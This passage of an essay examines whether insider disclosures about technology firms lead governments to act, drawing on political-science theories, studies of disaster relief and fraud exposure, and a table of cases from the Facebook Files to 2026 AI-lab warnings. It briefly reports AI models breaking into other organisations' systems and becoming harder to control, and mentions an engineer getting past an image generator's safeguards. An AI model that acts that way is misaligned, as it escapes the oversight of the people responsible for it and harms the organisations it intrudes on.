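Both chief executives publicly called for regulation, but their companies did not get it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". On the day of the White House accord, Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that data centres had provoked opposition from both parties. Every cause in the table could have contributed to that meeting, and nobody outside the White House can say which were necessary.

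### Three theories of attention

Political scientists have tried for decades to explain when public attention turns into policy. Three of their theories make different predictions about AI.

#### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people consider important more than it influences their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 presidential election by interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the amount of coverage each issue received almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. This correlation doesn't prove that coverage influenced the voters, but the 2017 experiment with small news outlets showed that coverage can cause public discussion.

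If the theory applies to AI, disclosures should make the subject a higher priority for voters without necessarily changing their opinions. Polls between August and October 2026 showed roughly this pattern. The theory doesn't predict whether or how a government will respond.

#### Policy windows

John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a government acts on a new issue when, at the same time, officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. He based the theory largely on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. The media seemed important in 26% of the interviews, compared with 84% for interest groups.

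September 2026 fits Kingdon's theory well. The break-ins and warnings had given Congress a problem to address, and members had several bills ready, but the president and the Speaker were opposed. The theory predicts a lot of activity and no law here. It also predicts that any law that does pass will resemble a proposal written before the disclosure. Solender similarly notes that large bipartisan laws in the 2021–22 Congress followed crises, including the pandemic.

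The theory's weakness is that someone can use it to explain almost any failure afterwards by saying that the politics were wrong, so a fair test requires a prediction made in advance. When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, the theory predicts more hearings and markups even if no insider says anything new, but no strong law while Trump opposes one.

#### The issue-attention cycle

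In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. Experts worry about the problem before most people notice it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people are briefly confident that the country can fix the problem. As they gradually realise how much a solution would cost, they lose interest and turn to another problem. Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm often survived it.

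If Downs is right, a government has only a short time to act, and voluntary promises that take months to carry out are risky because nobody may be paying attention by the deadline. He expected the cycle mainly where most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, which is true of loss of control so far. But attention to AI was still rising in October, a month after Coxon's posts, and reporters kept getting new incidents to cover. A fall in interest in 2027 would support his theory if the models remain just as hard to control, but not if interest falls because labs have fixed the problem.

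### How competing news changed disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television covered the shooting instead of the storm. The storm's victims received no US government relief. A year earlier, when there was less other news, American television had covered a storm of about the same size. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which released aid.

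*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether news coverage of foreign disasters leads the US government to send aid. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would mislead, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid. The study therefore measured how busy the news was with unrelated subjects, using the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. Neither should be related to how severe a disaster is.

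"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examines 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. American networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 19%. When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by 5 points and the chance of relief fell by 6.

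If other news affects relief only by reducing coverage of the disaster, then the effect of coverage on relief is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage. For the 2.4 extra minutes, that is 3 ÷ 4, or about 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect at about 68 points after allowing for other differences, with a standard error of 25. The 95% range therefore runs from about 19 points to the maximum possible, so the effect is almost certainly real but its size is very uncertain.

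This large effect applies only to disasters that would make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. A catastrophe such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received aid without any television coverage, and many small disasters would have received none even if television had covered them. The average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

This study of U.S. disaster relief is the best available evidence that news coverage can cause a government to act, and part of it applies to AI. Declaring a disaster was easy because an ambassador could do it alone. At the time, a declaration let the mission spend up to $25,000 immediately, and more money often followed from Washington. Sending a letter to a company or issuing a ministerial summons is a similar decision, but the study provides little evidence about whether coverage leads to laws.

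The finding also applies better to obscure disclosures than to famous ones. Coxon's posts would have reached Congress in almost any week, but a complaint from an unknown engineer might get an official's attention only if a newspaper had space for it. Researchers could in principle repeat the study with AI disclosures, but they would need far more cases. Unlike the timing of earthquakes, the timing of AI disclosures also isn't random, because reporters and companies choose when to publish.

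Eisensee and Strömberg found that the type of disaster also affected its chance of news coverage. For every person killed by a volcano, about 40,000 had to die in a drought for the same chance of coverage. Gradual dangers are evidently much harder to get on television than sudden ones, which may help explain why a break-in at a named company is easier to report than a slow decline in how well researchers can monitor their models.

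### Who exposes corporate fraud

Government action also depends on somebody discovering the problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets above $750 million, excluding lawsuits that looked frivolous. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed each fraud.

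Employees revealed the fraud in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7%. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24%.

Dyck and colleagues credited the media with a case only if reporters had found the fraud themselves. If an article relied on an unnamed employee, they credited employees. They looked for whoever started the chain of events, who was often not the person the public remembered. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already coming out when her information appeared. The same caution applies to Coxon, the best-known critic of September 2026, who spoke after the companies had announced the break-ins.

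The study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers affected who exposed fraud. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Money also seemed to matter, since employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

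These results support New York's proposed whistleblower rewards. They also support giving auditors a clear duty to look for problems, which the White House accord does not clearly do. They give little reason to expect that a ban on retaliation would produce many more disclosures. In 82% of the cases with named employees, the employee alleged being fired, pressured to quit or given significantly different responsibilities.

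But the comparison is limited because fraud differs from AI risk. Fraud is already illegal, and investors can sue over it. The researchers could check the dates they picked against share prices, which fell by an average of 20% around those dates. A danger inside a private lab may not break any law or affect any share price. The study also includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many employees said nothing, and it doesn't measure whether coverage made officials act.

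### The Facebook Files after five years

More time has passed since an older leak at Facebook, so more is known about what followed. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. On 13 September that year, The Wall Street Journal began publishing "The Facebook Files", a series of articles based on them. The best-known documents concerned Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Facebook said the articles misrepresented its research, but it soon paused work on a version of Instagram for children.

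Officials in three places took up the same documents, and their results were very different.

In the United States, members of Congress wrote to Facebook within two days, and Haugen testified in the Senate on 5 October. Senators Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so it lapsed and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. State attorneys general made more progress using existing laws. A group of them opened an investigation in November 2021, and 33 states sued Meta together in October 2023.

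Britain had published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, four months before the leak. Haugen gave evidence to the committee examining it that October. Parliament passed the Act two years later, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Some provisions became stricter after she testified. For example, the government had originally planned to wait two years before executives could be prosecuted for obstructing the regulator's requests for information, but it cut the wait to two months. Her testimony may have contributed to these changes, but the committee heard many other witnesses, and ministers had their own reasons to look tough.

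The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act even earlier, in December 2020. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, negotiators agreed on the text in April 2022, and the act applied to the largest platforms from August 2023. In 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta, partly over its effects on minors.

Kingdon's theory explains this pattern better than the amount of coverage does. The leak was at least as big a story in the United States as in Europe, but Britain and the EU had draft laws and governments that wanted to pass them. Both laws would probably have passed in some form without Haugen. The strongest case for her influence is that she improved particular clauses and made it harder for companies to weaken them. The Senate's overwhelming vote almost three years after the leak also counts against a simple version of Downs's cycle,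 because interest in children's safety had clearly not disappeared.

Legislators working on AI are in a better position than American legislators were in 2021, because several bills are already written. They also face stronger opposition, since slowing the development of frontier models divides politicians much more than protecting children does.

### Disclosures that led to little

A history that covers only famous leaks makes disclosure look more effective than it is. In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that he could bypass the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He reported this internally, then published an open letter, which Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general.

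On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which used the same model. He said it produced violent and sexualised images from harmless prompts, and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. CNBC covered the letter and reproduced some of his results. Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter, but no resulting investigation or order is known.

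Jones did much of what people advise whistleblowers to do. He raised the problem with his managers first, spoke under his own name, approached authorities, and gave examples that anyone with the product could test. Microsoft's quick change may have reduced the pressure on officials. His complaint also had no identified victim and came when image generators were causing many other scandals.

The resignations of February 2026 that Barrett described had even less visible effect on governments. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his public letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. No known hearing or official inquiry resulted from either departure.

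Coxon offered much the same kind of evidence seven months later and got a much bigger response. By then the models had broken into other organisations' systems. Serving staff at Anthropic also endorsed his warning in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies this endorsement as the difference from earlier resignations. His message was also simpler. With only two moments to compare, it isn't possible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

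By contrast, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI that same February over the Tumbler Ridge account. Officials were evidently willing to act on information from inside an AI lab when it concerned people who had already died.

### The cases compared

The table shows the number of days from publication to the first official act, meaning a letter, summons, inquiry, hearing or anything stronger. Comments and social media posts don't count.

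| Case | Evidence | Days to first official act | Strongest act | Binding result | Main rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Files, 2021 | Internal documents | 2 | British and EU laws | Yes, in Britain and the EU | Both laws already in draft |
| Shane Jones, March 2024 | His own tests | None known | None known | None | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's exit papers, May 2024 | Internal documents | 66 | Federal whistleblower bill | None | Claims of rushed safety tests; complaint to the SEC |
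| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Internal document | 1 | FTC orders | Seven companies had to answer | Lawsuit over a teenager's death |
| Resignations, February 2026 | Personal judgement | None known | None known | None | Not applicable |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Anonymous accounts of a debate | 4 at most | Ministers' summons | None | The shooting itself |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Personal judgement | 7 at most | New York's subpoena and sworn hearing | One company had to respond | Break-ins; chief executives' calls |
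| Emails about OpenAI's monitoring, September 2026 | Emails that reporters viewed | 30 | Letter from 20 House Democrats | None | The Hugging Face attack; three dismissals |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Anonymous interviews | None clearly linked by early December | Senators' statements only | None | Not applicable |

The seven-day count for Coxon is generous, because it ends with a senators' letter that cited the break-ins. The White House published its deadlines for the accord nine days after the Axios report, but the accord was already two months old. For comparison, OpenAI's own announcement of the Hugging Face attack, without a leak, led to Casar's first letters 20 days later.

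Officials responded fastest to the Facebook Files, Meta's chatbot rules and the Tumbler Ridge account, all of which concerned children or people who had already been hurt. Documents alone did not guarantee a fast response, as the exit papers and the monitoring emails show. Governments took binding action only where an official already had the power to issue an order or a legislature already had a draft bill. Coverage seems to affect when officials act and which problem they address, while existing laws and bills largely determine what they can do about it.

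Nine cases are very weak support for any of this. Four of them drew an official act within a week, including all three that concerned children or people already hurt. If the type of case made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the four quick ones is 4 in 84, or about 5%. But this result depends on a debatable classification. Jones also warned that children could see the images, and if his case belongs with those three, the chance of a pattern at least as strong rises to 21 in 126, or about 17%.

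Even the 5% figure is too favourable, because the calculation tested a pattern that was already visible in the table. The sample also consists mostly of cases that became famous. A better sample would start with every warning that employees sent to a reporter or an official, including those nobody published or answered, but no public list of these warnings exists.
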